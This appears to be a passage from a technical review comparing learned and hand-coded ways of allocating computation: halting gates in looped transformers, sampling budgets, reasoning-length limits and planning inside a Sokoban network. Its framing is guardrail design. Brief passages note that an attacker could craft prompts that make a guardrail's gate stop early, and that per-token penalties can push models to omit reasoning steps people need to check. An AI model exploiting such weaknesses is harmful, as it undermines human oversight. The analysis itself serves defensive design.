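$$\sigma\big(50\,(I-0.005)\big).$$

A loop that lowers the loss by 0.1 gives a target probability of continuing of 99%. A loop that brings no improvement still gives a target of 44%, so a gate that matched its targets perfectly would never put the probability of stopping above 56%. This may be one reason why Ouro saves few loops in practice. Wu and colleagues found that the 2.6-billion-parameter model runs an average of 3.55 of its 4 loops at the threshold where it keeps its quality.

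In Ouro's own evaluation, the second stage of training improved accuracy by two to three percentage points at most average depths. The fully trained gate also beat a hand-coded rule that stops when the internal state settles, though the rule was only one or two points behind at two to three loops.

Popescu and colleagues compared the released models' gate with a wider choice of hand-coded rules, on six benchmarks for each of the two model sizes. In each of the twelve cases, they used validation data to select the best rule. The selected rule was more accurate than the gate in five cases, less accurate in six and tied in one. It used fewer loops in seven cases, including three in which it was also more accurate.

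The gate and the rules score almost equally. Averaged over the twelve cases, the gate leads by 0.3 percentage points and uses slightly more loops (3.27 against 3.21). Its largest lead is 1.8 points, or nine questions out of 500, on the science benchmark OpenBookQA, where it uses 3.78 loops and the rule uses 2.63. No rule leads the gate by more than 0.3 points in any case. All the figures come from single runs.

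The result also depends on choosing a different rule for each benchmark. A rule that compares the direction of successive internal states was the best choice in seven of the twelve cases, yet a similar rule ran 5.8 loops on the arithmetic task. A designer who had to fix one rule in advance for all kinds of questions would probably do somewhat worse than these figures. A trained gate reduces the need for this choice, although the designer must still set its threshold.

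Popescu and colleagues also estimated running times for the smaller Ouro model on four benchmarks. With the gate, the model ran 1.24 to 1.58 times as fast as with all four loops and lost 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. On three of the benchmarks, hand-coded rules made it 1.21 to 1.40 times as fast and lost 0.2 to 1.2 points. On the fourth, OpenBookQA, the selected rule nearly doubled the speed but lost 3.6 points. Running all four loops was the most accurate option on every benchmark, so a fixed maximum depth would have been the safest choice for a guardrail with enough computing time.

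### Where a trained gate does better

*RecurTrace* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest benefit from a trained gate. The team froze the weights of Qwen3, an existing language model, and looped three of its middle layers, adding a small memory of earlier loops. They drew the number of loops at random during training, so the gate did not affect which depths the network was trained at. They trained the gate to continue if any deeper loop would lower the loss on that question by more than a set margin.

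On 2,400 mathematical word problems, the version with 1.7 billion parameters gave these results:

| Stopping method | Accuracy | Average loops |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth of 2 loops | 54.7% | 2.00 |
| Fixed depth of 8 loops | 53.6% | 8.00 |
| Fixed depth of 16 loops | 47.5% | 16.00 |
| Hand-coded confidence rule | 54.1% | 5.63 |
| Trained gate, at least 2 loops | 56.9% | 2.04 |
| ACT or PonderNet gate | 50.0% | 1.00 |

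Too many loops hurt performance on this task, so low confidence is a poor reason to continue. The confidence rule ran more than twice as many loops as the trained gate and did slightly worse than a fixed depth of two. Confidence can be low because the model has not finished or because it cannot solve the question, and more loops help only in the first case. The gate's training target distinguishes the two cases, at least on the training data.

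The gate's entire gain came from a small number of questions. Wang and colleagues required at least two loops, and 97.3% of questions stopped there. About 65 questions per training seed went deeper. Of these, 56 changed from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong. Without the hand-set minimum, the gate mostly stopped after one loop, so the winning system combined a hand-coded minimum with a trained decision about when to go beyond it. On five other benchmarks, each with its own trained gate and threshold, the gates beat the best fixed depth by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points.

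A good gate should estimate what decision theorists call the value of computation, which is not the same as difficulty. The gates that Wu and colleagues trained mostly tracked difficulty. The number of loops a token received correlated at about 0.5 with its final loss but only about 0.2 with the improvement from extra loops. Tokens in the hardest fifth got the most loops, although those in the middle fifth gained the most from them. Ouro's training target has a related weakness. It is based only on the latest loop, so it can train the gate to stop just before a loop that would have helped.

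Reinforcement learning is another way to train a gate. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) samples a number of loops from the gate's probabilities, trains the network only at that depth, and rewards the gate for a low loss. The gate again controls which depths get trained, so the problem that Popescu and colleagues found could recur.

Sapunov's sudoku network offers weaker support for learned stopping. With ACT, it solved 56.9% of puzzles, and the result varied little between seeds. With a fixed depth of 18 loops, it averaged 53.4%, but runs ranged from 44.9% to 63.4%. When Sapunov phased in a small penalty on loops, ACT solved 57.0% with about a third fewer loops. In the one run that applied the same penalty from the start of training, it solved only 3.8%. But the best fixed-depth run beat every ACT run, and the comparison did not include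 a fixed depth of 11 or 12 loops, which would have matched ACT's computation. Sapunov attributes the steadier results to the blending of states from all loops, a benefit that fixed blending weights might also provide.

### A fixed total with a learned division

*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combined a fixed budget with learned allocation. In the version that worked best, all tokens pass through the first loop, two-thirds through the second and one-third through the third. The designers set these fractions, and therefore the total compute, while a small trained router selects which tokens continue.

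With equal training computation and a maximum of three loops, this design averaged 42.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 41.5% for a network that ran three loops on every token. In another version, the router chose one, two or three loops for each token separately, and accuracy fell to 40.0%, below the fixed-depth network.

Much of the gain came from extra training data. Skipping loops saves computation, so the network could train on 30 billion tokens with the computation otherwise needed for 20 billion. When trained on the same 20 billion tokens, it led by only 0.3 points, although it used a third less computation. Bae and colleagues did not compare the router with a hand-coded way of picking tokens, such as continuing with the third whose predictions were least confident.

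For the Scientist AI, this suggests fixing the total number of loops for each batch of queries and letting a trained component divide them among the queries. The total would be as easy to audit as any other fixed budget. But because the queries would share that total, a batch with many difficult but harmless queries could leave less computation for a harm estimate.

### What a gate responds to

A gate can also stop at the right moment without closely tracking the model's internal state. In *Architectural Proprioception in State Space Models*, Noon (2026) trained very small networks, with about 5 million parameters, to write out a calculation step by step and signal when to stop. The transformers signalled almost perfectly, but their signal was only weakly related to how settled their internal state was. Noon concludes that they had learned to recognise the text that comes just before an answer,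 such as the word "Result". In state space models, which compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size, the signal followed the internal state closely.

Noon then retrained the networks on a different arithmetic task while keeping their gates frozen. The state space models' gates scored 94.5% on a combined measure of missed and false stops, and the transformers' gates scored 86.4%. The transformers' gates had been slightly ahead before this retraining, so the evidence that one kind of gate generalises better is mixed. Still, if a guardrail's gate relies on surface wording, an attacker could write a prompt that makes it stop early.

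Looping can also reduce accuracy. Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2026), in *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models*, gave several small networks the same amount of computation and switched early stopping off. On addition, an ordinary network got 80% of the characters right, a simple looped network 66% and a more elaborate nested design 12%. These figures suggest that if a designer adopts loops only to make depth adjustable, the lost accuracy could outweigh the computation that early stopping saves, though they don't help in choosing between stopping methods.

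### Waiting for the slowest token

Most of these comparisons count the average number of loops per token. Wu and colleagues show that this can greatly overstate the saving. They trained looped language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and a maximum of eight loops. When they trained on a blend of the states from all loops, the gates' probabilities implied an average of fewer than four loops, but under a 90% threshold the tokens ran an average of 7.6 to 7.9 loops. As in the four-loop example above, a token with more than 10% of its probability on the last loop runs all eight, however low its average.

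Scoring each loop separately fixed this, but only with a strong preference for early loops. Tokens then stopped after about three loops. At that depth, the models' prediction error was about 0.02 bits per byte of text lower than that of a network without a gate, trained at random depths and run for a fixed three loops. For comparison, the gap between the smallest and largest models in the study was 0.24.

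The gate accounts for only part of this lead. When Wu and colleagues kept the same loop counts but shuffled them among the tokens, the model lost about two-fifths of its advantage. The rest came mainly from the model being better at shallow depths in general. A network trained to run about three loops every time did as well as the gated one.

Batching removed most of the lead, because servers process many texts at once and each pass continues until its slowest token has finished. With 32 texts together, a pass took 4.4 to 4.7 loops, even though the average token stopped after about three. A network without a gate, running at a fixed depth of 4.4 to 4.7 loops, was almost as good. Batching also reduced the savings in Ouro, where tokens skipped about 10% of their loops on average but a batch of 32 skipped only about 1%.

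Hand-coded stopping rules have the same problem, but fixed depth does not. The problem would affect the Scientist AI if its scaffold evaluated many sets of latent statements at once, which is the natural way to run the averaged route quickly. One remedy is to fill a finished token's place with a token from another text, which is possible because every loop uses the same weights. With this method, Bae and colleagues' networks generated text up to 2.06 times as fast as an ordinary network, with slightly worse predictions.

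### Larger models and harmful requests

The networks in these comparisons of stopping methods have between 3 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, and the few trends across sizes give little guidance. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the gate's lead in batched use grew from zero at 140 million parameters to 0.003 bits per byte at 770 million, which is still tiny. RecurTrace's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning grew from 0.6 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.4 points at 8 billion, but those tests used a fixed depth of two loops without the gate, so they are evidence only for looping with a memory. The ranking of hand-coded and trained stopping already changes between arithmetic and word problems at small scale, so neither ranking is a safe assumption for a frontier model.

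Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure for a guardrail. Zhu and colleagues gave both Ouro models 330 harmful prompts and varied the number of loops from one to eight. The responses became less harmful with more loops, even beyond the four used in training. In the smaller model, the internal states for harmful and harmless prompts also moved further apart, and most unsafe responses came from prompts near the boundary between the two groups.

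A method that reduces the average number of loops could therefore stop early on requests that the model has not yet recognised as harmful. A confidence rule would continue on these requests only if the model were also unsure about its answer, and a trained gate would continue only if its training had included enough such cases. A hand-set minimum depth for harm queries would protect against both failures, and RecurTrace, which has a two-loop minimum, shows that a trained gate can work with a minimum in place.

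## Experiments on sampling and reasoning length

Suppose a system can make 200 attempts in total on 100 questions and has a checker that judges every answer correctly. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.2 on the other half. The number of questions the system solves depends on how it divides the attempts among them.

| Rule | Easy half solved | Hard half solved | Total |
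|---|---|---|---|
| Two attempts per question | 49.5 | 18.0 | 67.5 |
| One per easy question, three per hard one | 45.0 | 24.4 | 69.4 |
| Keep retrying unsolved questions, stop at each success | 50.0 | 28.9 | 78.9 |

The best split that can be fixed in advance, even with knowledge of which questions are hard, is one attempt per easy question and three per hard question. It solves only 1.9 more questions than an equal split. Stopping work on each question once it is solved gains 11.4 over the equal split. The easy half then uses about 56 attempts, which leaves 144 for the hard half, and a fifth of those attempts succeed. This method simply cycles through the unsolved questions until the attempts run out. It requires no information about which questions are hard, and a trained controller with that information could not do better here.

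If the success rate per attempt on the harder questions is 0.001 instead of 0.2, two attempts per question solve 49.6 questions and stopping at each success solves 50.1, so the gain almost disappears. Making one attempt on each easier question and three on each harder one solves only 45.1, because it takes attempts away from questions they would have helped solve.

### Hard questions and hopeless ones

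If a question has a pass rate *p* and the system already plans *k* attempts at it, one more raises the chance of solving it by

$$p(1-p)^k.$$

After three samples (*k* = 3), one more sample raises the chance of at least one correct answer by 0.001 for a question with a pass rate *p* of 0.9, by 0.10 for a pass rate of 0.2, and by 0.001 for a pass rate of 0.001. The increase is largest at *p* = 1/(*k* + 1), so the best split favours questions of intermediate difficulty and spends no more samples on those that are too hard to solve at the current budget.

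Many published methods give harder questions more attempts. Jinhyung Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, measured the loss from doing this by replaying stored answers from older language models, up to 10,000 per problem. The budget averaged 16 attempts per problem. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt was right. Every rule used the true pass rates to set the number of attempts for each problem in advance. One rule gave each problem enough attempts for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. Another sorted the problems into three tiers and gave them attempts in the ratio 21:30:45. The table shows how much of the best possible gain over an equal split each rule achieved.

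| Problems and model | Average pass rate | Best possible gain (points) | Captured by the 95% rule | Captured by three tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 0.013 | 8.4 | 0% | −34% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 0.074 | 6.0 | 2% | −16% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 0.093 | 7.4 | 13% | −34% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 0.268 | 6.3 | 50% | 15% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 0.479 | 7.6 | 74% | 32% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 0.768 | 1.9 | 93% | 28% |

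On workloads that the model mostly fails, the 95% rule captured at most 13% of the gain, and the tiers did worse than an equal split. The rule's performance also depended on the budget. It captured at least half of the gain when the average number of attempts times the average pass rate was 4 or more, and at most 13% when the product was 1.5 or less. In a survey of 221 papers on allocating computation in language models, Bae found at least 13 that give the hardest questions the most attempts. Most of them tested at budgets where this does little harm. Language models did much of the survey's labeling, so the count is approximate.

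### Information about the question matters more than the policy

When a checker is available, the baseline is the rule from the 100-question example, which cycles through the unsolved questions. Bae compared it with three standard policies, including Thompson sampling, which draws a pass rate for each question from that question's current probability distribution and tries the question with the highest draw. When the policies started with the same distribution for every question, none beat the baseline by more than 0.3 points.

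Using a related model's past results on the same questions to set the starting beliefs made a large difference. On the hardest workload, it raised the share of problems Thompson sampling solved from 14% to 27%, and the other two policies gained about as much. The gain shrank as Bae added noise to the past results. For Thompson sampling, it disappeared when the rank correlation between those results and the true pass rates fell to between 0.3 and 0.4.

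Sources of information that were easier to obtain rarely exceeded that level. Gemini and Claude rated the problems' difficulty from their text, but the ratings correlated at only 0.36 to 0.40 with the weakest models' pass rates and added at most 1.7 points. Even good information can reduce performance. On one easier workload, where the baseline already solved 91% of the questions, Thompson sampling with a related model's results lost 4.2 points because it withheld attempts from the few hard questions that remained. Mixing those results with the average over all questions removed the loss.

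Bae did not test a trained policy, so these results don't rule out a benefit from one. But they suggest that the benefit would depend on what the policy can infer about a question before using much compute on it. A system that answers new questions has no record of past runs on them, and Bae recommends the simple baseline in that case.

The checker must also reject nearly all wrong answers. When it accepted 5% of them, the gain from Thompson sampling on the hardest workload fell from 11.1 points to 0.6. At that rate, 16 attempts at a question the model cannot solve have a 56% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes, which removes the question from the pool unsolved. Wrongly rejecting 20% of right answers did not cause a similar loss. Most trained checkers would accept too many wrong answers on hard problems. On difficult graduate-level science questions, nine reward models (networks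 trained to score answers) distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance.

### Trying again with a different prompt

A second attempt at a question can use a different prompt from the first. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) describes a system that works in four rounds. The first round uses the same prompt for every question. Later rounds retry only the unsolved questions, and add to each prompt up to three similar questions from the same test with the model's latest answers to them. A checker with access to the true answers determines which questions are solved.

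The experiments covered five benchmarks and four model configurations, with two baselines. One stopped working on a question once it was solved but never changed the prompt. The other spread about the same number of output tokens evenly over all questions. Averaged over 19 of the 20 combinations, stopping at each success solved about 0.9 percentage points more questions than the even spread, and changing the prompts added another 5.8 points. The average omits one combination because its entry looks like a misprint.

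So stopping on success added very little here, compared with 11.4 questions in the invented example, probably because most questions left after the first round were almost impossible to solve with the original prompt. Predicting difficulty did not help either. On one set of maths problems, a system that gave more attempts to questions a stronger model had rated harder solved 51.5%, compared with 52.9% for stopping at each success and 66.2% for the changed prompts.

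The gain needs similar questions to learn from. On 60 deliberately dissimilar questions, the method solved 33 and stopping at each success solved 32.

Improvement from a growing pool of past answers also differs in kind from improvement through extra computation. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish methods that change a model's state during use from methods that only compute more. They count prompts and external memory as state, so the pool is state by their standard. The Scientist AI's Predictor has to be stateless, so its designers could not adopt this method without weakening one of their safeguards.

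### Votes without a checker

Many systems have no checker and instead take a majority vote among their samples. Taking more samples can then lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, a majority vote among three samples is right only 35% of the time.

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained a classifier to choose the number of votes. For each of three models, they collected 48 answers to each of 200 competition maths problems and estimated the accuracy of votes with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 samples. They then calculated which number of samples *b* maximises

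$$\text{accuracy}(b)-\lambda b$$

for each question, and adjusted the price λ until the average number of samples fitted the budget. The classifier learned to predict this number from 16 simple features, such as the length of the question and how many numbers it contains. For DeepSeek-V3 and a budget of three samples per question, the results were:

| Method | Average samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
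| Fixed number | 2.00 | 51.7% |
| Random numbers | 2.98 | 53.4% |
| More samples for longer questions | 3.02 | 52.9% |
| Trained classifier | 2.73 | 57.5% |
| Best choice for each question | 3.02 | 58.6% |

The classifier's 5.8-point lead over a fixed number of samples is misleading. The allowed numbers did not include three, so the fixed baseline used two, and a vote between two samples is no better than a single sample because nothing breaks a tie. A fairer comparison is with randomly chosen numbers of samples, which the classifier beat by 4.1 points while using slightly fewer samples. Zhai and colleagues did not report results for a fixed vote of three samples.

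Even that lead may shrink on new questions. Accuracy varied by only about 0.1 points between three random divisions of the data, which would be surprising if each test had used only the 40 questions held out from training, so the reported figures probably include training questions. In a separate comparison with ten divisions, accuracy varied by about 2 points, and the classifier picked the best number of samples 82% of the time, down from 91–99%. Always picking one sample would have been right 75% of the time. The classifier also relied mostly on surface features of the text, which Bae found to be weak predictors of pass rates on hard workloads.

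The calculated best choices are informative even if the classifier is not. With a budget of three, the best choice for 69% of the questions was a single sample. Voting over 16 samples improved accuracy by 7.2 points on problems of medium difficulty, 5.2 on easier ones and 2.9 on harder ones. Even with no penalty for using more samples, the best choices averaged only about 3.5 samples per question, because more votes often didn't improve the result.

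### Keeping the best of many solutions

In some problems, sampled answers cannot be checked as right or wrong or chosen by vote. A neural routing solver, for example, proposes round trips through a set of points and keeps the shortest one it finds. It can compare the lengths of two trips exactly but cannot determine whether a shorter trip exists. *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (Bae, 2026) tested three such solvers with an average budget of 100 samples per problem and measured how much longer the best trip was than a reference trip from a strong conventional solver.

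On problems like those in training, the best possible reallocation reduced this excess by only 0.7–2.5%. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar problems, it reduced the excess by 13.3% for one solver and 11.8% for another. The third solver performed well on the unfamiliar problems, and its excess fell by 0.5%. Variation in difficulty within a workload predicted the gain consistently, while average difficulty did not.

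A hand-coded rule took 20 samples of every problem and divided the rest according to how far the best trip was below the median one. It achieved 62–66% of the best possible gain on the two solvers that struggled. Fitting a curve to each problem's first samples and updating it once achieved 88–93%, but on the third solver the fitted curves did slightly worse than an equal split. In an earlier study, Bae trained a policy on seven features of the first samples. The policy reduced the excess by 10.5% and 12.1%, compared with 10.1% and 10.4% for the one-feature rule, but Bae measured the two in different ways, so the policy's small advantage may not be real.

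Improving the procedure for each sample helped far more than any change in allocation. Repeatedly removing inefficient crossings from the best trip takes about three milliseconds and cut one solver's average excess from 28.2% to 2.5%. Reallocation alone cut it to 24.3%, and reallocation made the result slightly worse when the crossings were also removed.

Bae also found that such experiments can easily exaggerate the value of reallocation. If researchers choose the best split using noisy estimates and then score it on the same estimates, the split looks good partly by luck. In Bae's experiments, this bias was 0.7–1.5 percentage points, about as large as the true gain on familiar problems. Zhai and colleagues' calculated best choices may have the same problem, because they estimated the accuracy of a vote of 16 from only three votes per question.

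### Limits on written reasoning

A reasoning model stops reasoning when it produces an end-of-reasoning marker, and it learns during training when to produce one. Ordinary reasoning models therefore already use learned allocation. A token limit overrides the model's decision only when the reasoning reaches that limit.

Suppose half of the questions need 500 tokens of reasoning and the other half need 4,000. A limit of 2,000 tokens has no effect on the first half, but it stops the model partway through every question in the second half, after 2,000 tokens of reasoning. The model uses an average of 1,250 tokens per question instead of 2,250, but it completes its reasoning on only half of the questions.

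The strictest limit on reasoning is zero tokens, which means the model answers immediately. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, first published in 2024, compares immediate answers with written reasoning on questions about science, common sense, maths and logic. About 260 tokens of reasoning raised the average score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 33.5 to only 34.8, while about 250 tokens raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 45.8 to 56.4. The benefit came mainly from maths and logic, so using the same limit for all subjects would waste tokens on some and lose accuracy on others.

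Designers can also train a model to keep to a length that the operator states. A system called BudgetThinker inserts special tokens into the text that tell the model how much of its budget remains, and uses reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on length. A simple reward of this kind is

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-\alpha\,|n-n^*|,$$

where the first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the number of tokens used and *n*\* is the stated number.

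The operator sets a target length and the model determines how to use the tokens, but α determines how closely the model keeps to that target. Suppose the operator asks for 1,000 tokens but a correct answer takes 3,000. If α is 0.0003, the long correct answer gets a reward of 0.4 and a wrong answer of the requested length gets 0, so training favours ignoring the limit. If α is 0.0006, the long answer's reward falls to −0.2 and training favours the wrong answer.

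### Rewarding only useful reasoning

A third approach lets the model choose the length and charges it for every token. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, the reward for a piece of reasoning *z* on question *x* with correct answer *y* is

$$\log\pi(y\mid z,x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\,\ell(z),$$

where π is the probability that the model itself gives to the answer, ℓ(*z*) is the number of tokens and γ is the price per token. This follows the definition of the value of computation, with the improvement in the answer first and the cost last.

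Training repeats three steps:

1. The model writes four pieces of reasoning for each question.
2. The procedure discards those that score below the average for that question, and can also discard those that lead to a wrong answer.
3. It trains a fresh copy of the original model on the rest.

The experiments used a penalty of 0.1 per token. Fifty extra tokens therefore lower the score by 5, while raising the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12. As a result, among pieces that lead to the right answer, the shorter ones nearly always score higher. The second term is the same for all four pieces, so it cancels. In practice, the method compares longer reasoning with shorter reasoning, and would compare reasoning with none only if the model happened to write nothing.

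With 3 billion parameters, the trained model used 23% fewer tokens than one trained by an older method that keeps any reasoning with a right answer. It scored 50.1, compared with 47.4 for the older method. With 8 billion parameters, it used 32% fewer tokens and scored 63.5, compared with 61.9. The two trained models also used 35% and 42% fewer tokens, respectively, than untrained models given examples of reasoning in the prompt.

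The reasoning also became more adaptive. The smaller trained model wrote up to 50% less on questions that the untrained model could answer immediately than on the others. Some of this difference may come from the model recognising the subject, since the questions that needed reasoning were mostly maths and logic. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* does not compare the method with hand-set token limits for each subject.

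A per-token penalty also rewards a model for leaving steps out of its written reasoning. This is harmless if the steps are redundant, but otherwise it could make the remaining reasoning harder for people to check.

### Learning how long to search

The same choice arose earlier in programs that play games by searching ahead. AlphaZero (2018) followed hand-written rules, running 800 steps of search per move in training and using a twentieth of its remaining time on each move in play. *Learning to Stop* (2020) adds a trained network that estimates at set checkpoints whether more search is worthwhile. The network was right more than 90% of the time, but a single mistake can lose a game, so the program stopped only when the network's confidence was very high.

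*Dynamic Thinker* (Kevin Wang, 2025) compared fixed and learned search lengths in two programs that used neural networks to steer their search. The task was to pack a knapsack with the most valuable selection from nine items without exceeding a weight limit. One program searched for a fixed number of steps before each choice, and Wang picked the best of six lengths, from 3 to 19 steps. The other could stop searching at any point and received a penalty for each step during training.

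The program with learned stopping scored higher in 18 of 23 combinations of task and penalty. On the basic task with a penalty of 0.001, it scored 0.954 with an average of 3.4 steps, while the best fixed length scored 0.932 with 9 steps. It learned to search more towards the end on the basic task, but most before the first choice on a task with a large bonus for a perfect solution.

Three of the flexible program's five losses came on the large-bonus task, when search was free or nearly free. With no penalty on search, it averaged 19.8 steps and scored 2.67, while a fixed length of 19 scored 2.77. As Branwen argues, the flexible program could in principle have imitated the fixed one, but training did not find that solution. The other two losses came at the highest penalty, where the flexible program searched too little and scored far less (1.21 against 1.60 on one task). A designer who trains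 the search length therefore still needs to compare it with a fixed one. Wang did not test a hand-coded stopping rule, so the experiment shows the value of adaptive search but not necessarily of learning it.

### What carries over to averaged explanations

Unlike most of these systems, the Scientist AI's averaged route usually has no checker, because nobody can yet confirm a probability about an open question. It also gains nothing from one lucky round, because the useful result is the average across rounds. If each round returns 0.7 or 0.1, a scaffold that kept only the lowest estimate of harm would almost always report 0.1. Extra rounds help by reducing the variance of the average.

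This changes which queries deserve more computation. If query *i* has a spread of σᵢ per round and gets *K*ᵢ rounds, its expected squared error is σᵢ²/*K*ᵢ. For a fixed total number of rounds, the sum of these errors is smallest when

$$K_i\propto\sigma_i,$$

a rule from survey statistics known as Neyman allocation. More uncertain queries always get more rounds, without the reversal that hopeless questions cause when the goal is a single success.

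Suppose the two invented compounds, with spreads of 0.29 and 0.02, share 32 rounds. An equal split gives each compound 16 rounds and leaves errors of 0.073 and 0.005. Neyman allocation gives them 30 and 2 rounds and leaves errors of 0.053 and 0.014, which lowers the average squared error by about 43%. As Bae also found for the routing solvers, the gain depends on how much the queries differ from one another, not on how hard they are on average.

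Getting the information for this rule takes fairly little compute, because the spread shows up in the first few rounds and no record of past runs is necessary. If the scaffold later discards the pilot, it avoids the bias from stopping early, though a pilot can still miss a rare scenario. The small pilots in the routing experiments suggest that such a rule could get most of the benefit without a trained controller, but those solvers kept their best sample instead of averaging.

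A question where the Explainer never proposes the mechanism that matters is like a hopeless question for the language models. In such a case, changing what the Explainer proposes might help more than any number of extra rounds, as changing the prompt did for the language models.

A guardrail's aim is often to decide correctly whether to release an answer, rather than to estimate a probability accurately. Cases near the release threshold then warrant the most computation. Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and the estimates from individual rounds have a standard deviation of 0.05. After four rounds, the standard error is 0.025. An estimate of 0.30 is then eight standard errors above the threshold, so the system can withhold the answer without more rounds. If the true probability is 0.09, it takes about 100 rounds for the gap to the threshold to equal two standard errors, and if it is 0.099, about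 10,000. A hand-coded rule with a cap on rounds can run more rounds in the 0.09 case and abstain in the 0.099 case.

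## What happens inside networks that run for a fixed time

A network with a fixed number of layers or loops can still have some metalevel control. At least one network trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban develops some plans and suppresses others within the fixed computation it gets for each move. It also walks in circles, apparently to gain more computing time. But no experiment described here shows a network estimating how much further computation would improve its answer. Many findings described as planning or hidden reasoning also have simpler explanations.

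### Four processes that are easy to confuse

| Process | What happens | Is the total computation still fixed? | Is it metalevel control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible use | The same layers do different work on different inputs | Yes | No |
| Early settling | The answer stops changing before the budget runs out, and the remaining steps idle | Yes | No |
| Line selection | Intermediate results determine which lines of search the network extends | Yes | Yes |
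| Outside computation | The network's outputs cause something outside it to run it for longer | No | Yes, if the outputs depend on whether more time would help |

Using the same layers for French grammar and long division is an example of flexible use. Any network that handles varied inputs does this, and it requires no choice between computations. Early settling wastes computation but would involve control only if something redirected the idle steps to other work.

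Line selection fits the broad definition of metalevel control because it determines which base-level computation comes next. The selection rule may still be crude. For example, a network could extend the most promising line each time without estimating the value of extending it.

### What each method can establish

Researchers study these processes with three methods:

- A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to read some piece of information from a network's internal state. If it succeeds, the state contains that information, but the network may not use it. Researchers often run the same probe on an untrained network, to check that the probe is not doing the work itself.
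- An intervention changes the internal state and measures the effect on the output. Researchers can copy in values from another input (patching), set a component to zero (ablation) or push the state in a chosen direction (steering). If the output changes, the altered part matters. If it doesn't, other parts may carry the same information.
- A behavioural test changes the network's circumstances, for instance by giving it more time, and measures how well it does. This can show that time helps, but not what the network does with it.

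Probing and patching can lead to different conclusions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that probes could decode the opponent's future moves from a chess network, but patching gave no conclusive evidence that the network used this information.

### A network that plans its pushes

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a small network of a type that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network has three main layers and runs through them three times before each move, so each move gets nine layers of computation in sequence. Its internal state carries over to the next move. It has no built-in search procedure.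 Training rewarded it for placing boxes and finishing levels, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step.

All three methods suggest that the network plans. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to read from the network's internal state which way a box on each square would next move. It predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. They then edited that state to change the predicted direction. The box moved in the chosen direction in 49% of cases, and in 82.5% of cases they could make it move in at least one of the three other directions.

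A similar probe predicted the player's own movements fairly accurately, scoring 72 out of 100 on a combined measure of missed and false predictions, compared with 86 for the box probe. But editing the state along that probe changed the player's move in only 7% of cases, so accurate prediction is not enough to show that editing along a probe will change the network's behavior.

In the behavioural test, Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network extra time at the start of each level by showing it the first position for six steps without carrying out the moves it chose. This added 54 layers of computation, and the network solved 4.7% more levels. (Their later paper gives the same figure for ten showings of the first position.) With more than 16 extra steps, the success rate fell slightly.

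During the extra time, the plan the probe could read grew longer and more accurate. The network could solve some levels only with the six extra steps. Without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on those levels. The extra computation seems to help mainly by preventing early pushes that block the rest of the solution.

### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism by reading the network's weights. The network stores planned movements in "path channels", grids of numbers in which a high value on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction. It builds a plan roughly as follows:

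1. The first layers mark a few likely movements next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. Other weights extend these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour continuing straight over turning.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights pass back along the path. This erases its last few steps and lets another route emerge.
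4. Where two routes would move a box in different directions, the directions inhibit each other until only the stronger remains.

Interventions support this account. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, and the slightly stronger one took over within two moves. When the team removed the weights that let the directions inhibit each other, both routes stayed active. Erasing the stored values in the 59 path channels reduced the success rate by 58%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels and 41% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, had similar mechanisms.

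This is a limited form of line selection. Intermediate results determine which routes continue to grow, but the network applies the same weights to every square at every step, so abandoning a bad route doesn't free any computation for a better one.

The two papers differ on whether this is search. The 2024 paper defines search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and picking the one with the highest value. It concludes, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this, because the team didn't find it holding several plans at the same time or comparing their values. The 2025 paper did find competing paths held at the same time. It calls the network a mesa-optimiser, arguing that the strength of a path works somewhat like an estimate of its value.

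The resemblance is loose, because path strength does not reflect a route's length even though every step reduces the network's reward. The network usually takes the shorter route because it connects a box to a target sooner, and the team used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. The evidence for competing plans is strong, but it does not show that the network compares their expected outcomes.

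### Walking in circles to gain time

The Sokoban network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. This can increase its expected reward even though each step subtracts 0.1. A four-step circle subtracts 0.4, while finishing a level adds 10. If later rewards count in full, the circle is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points.

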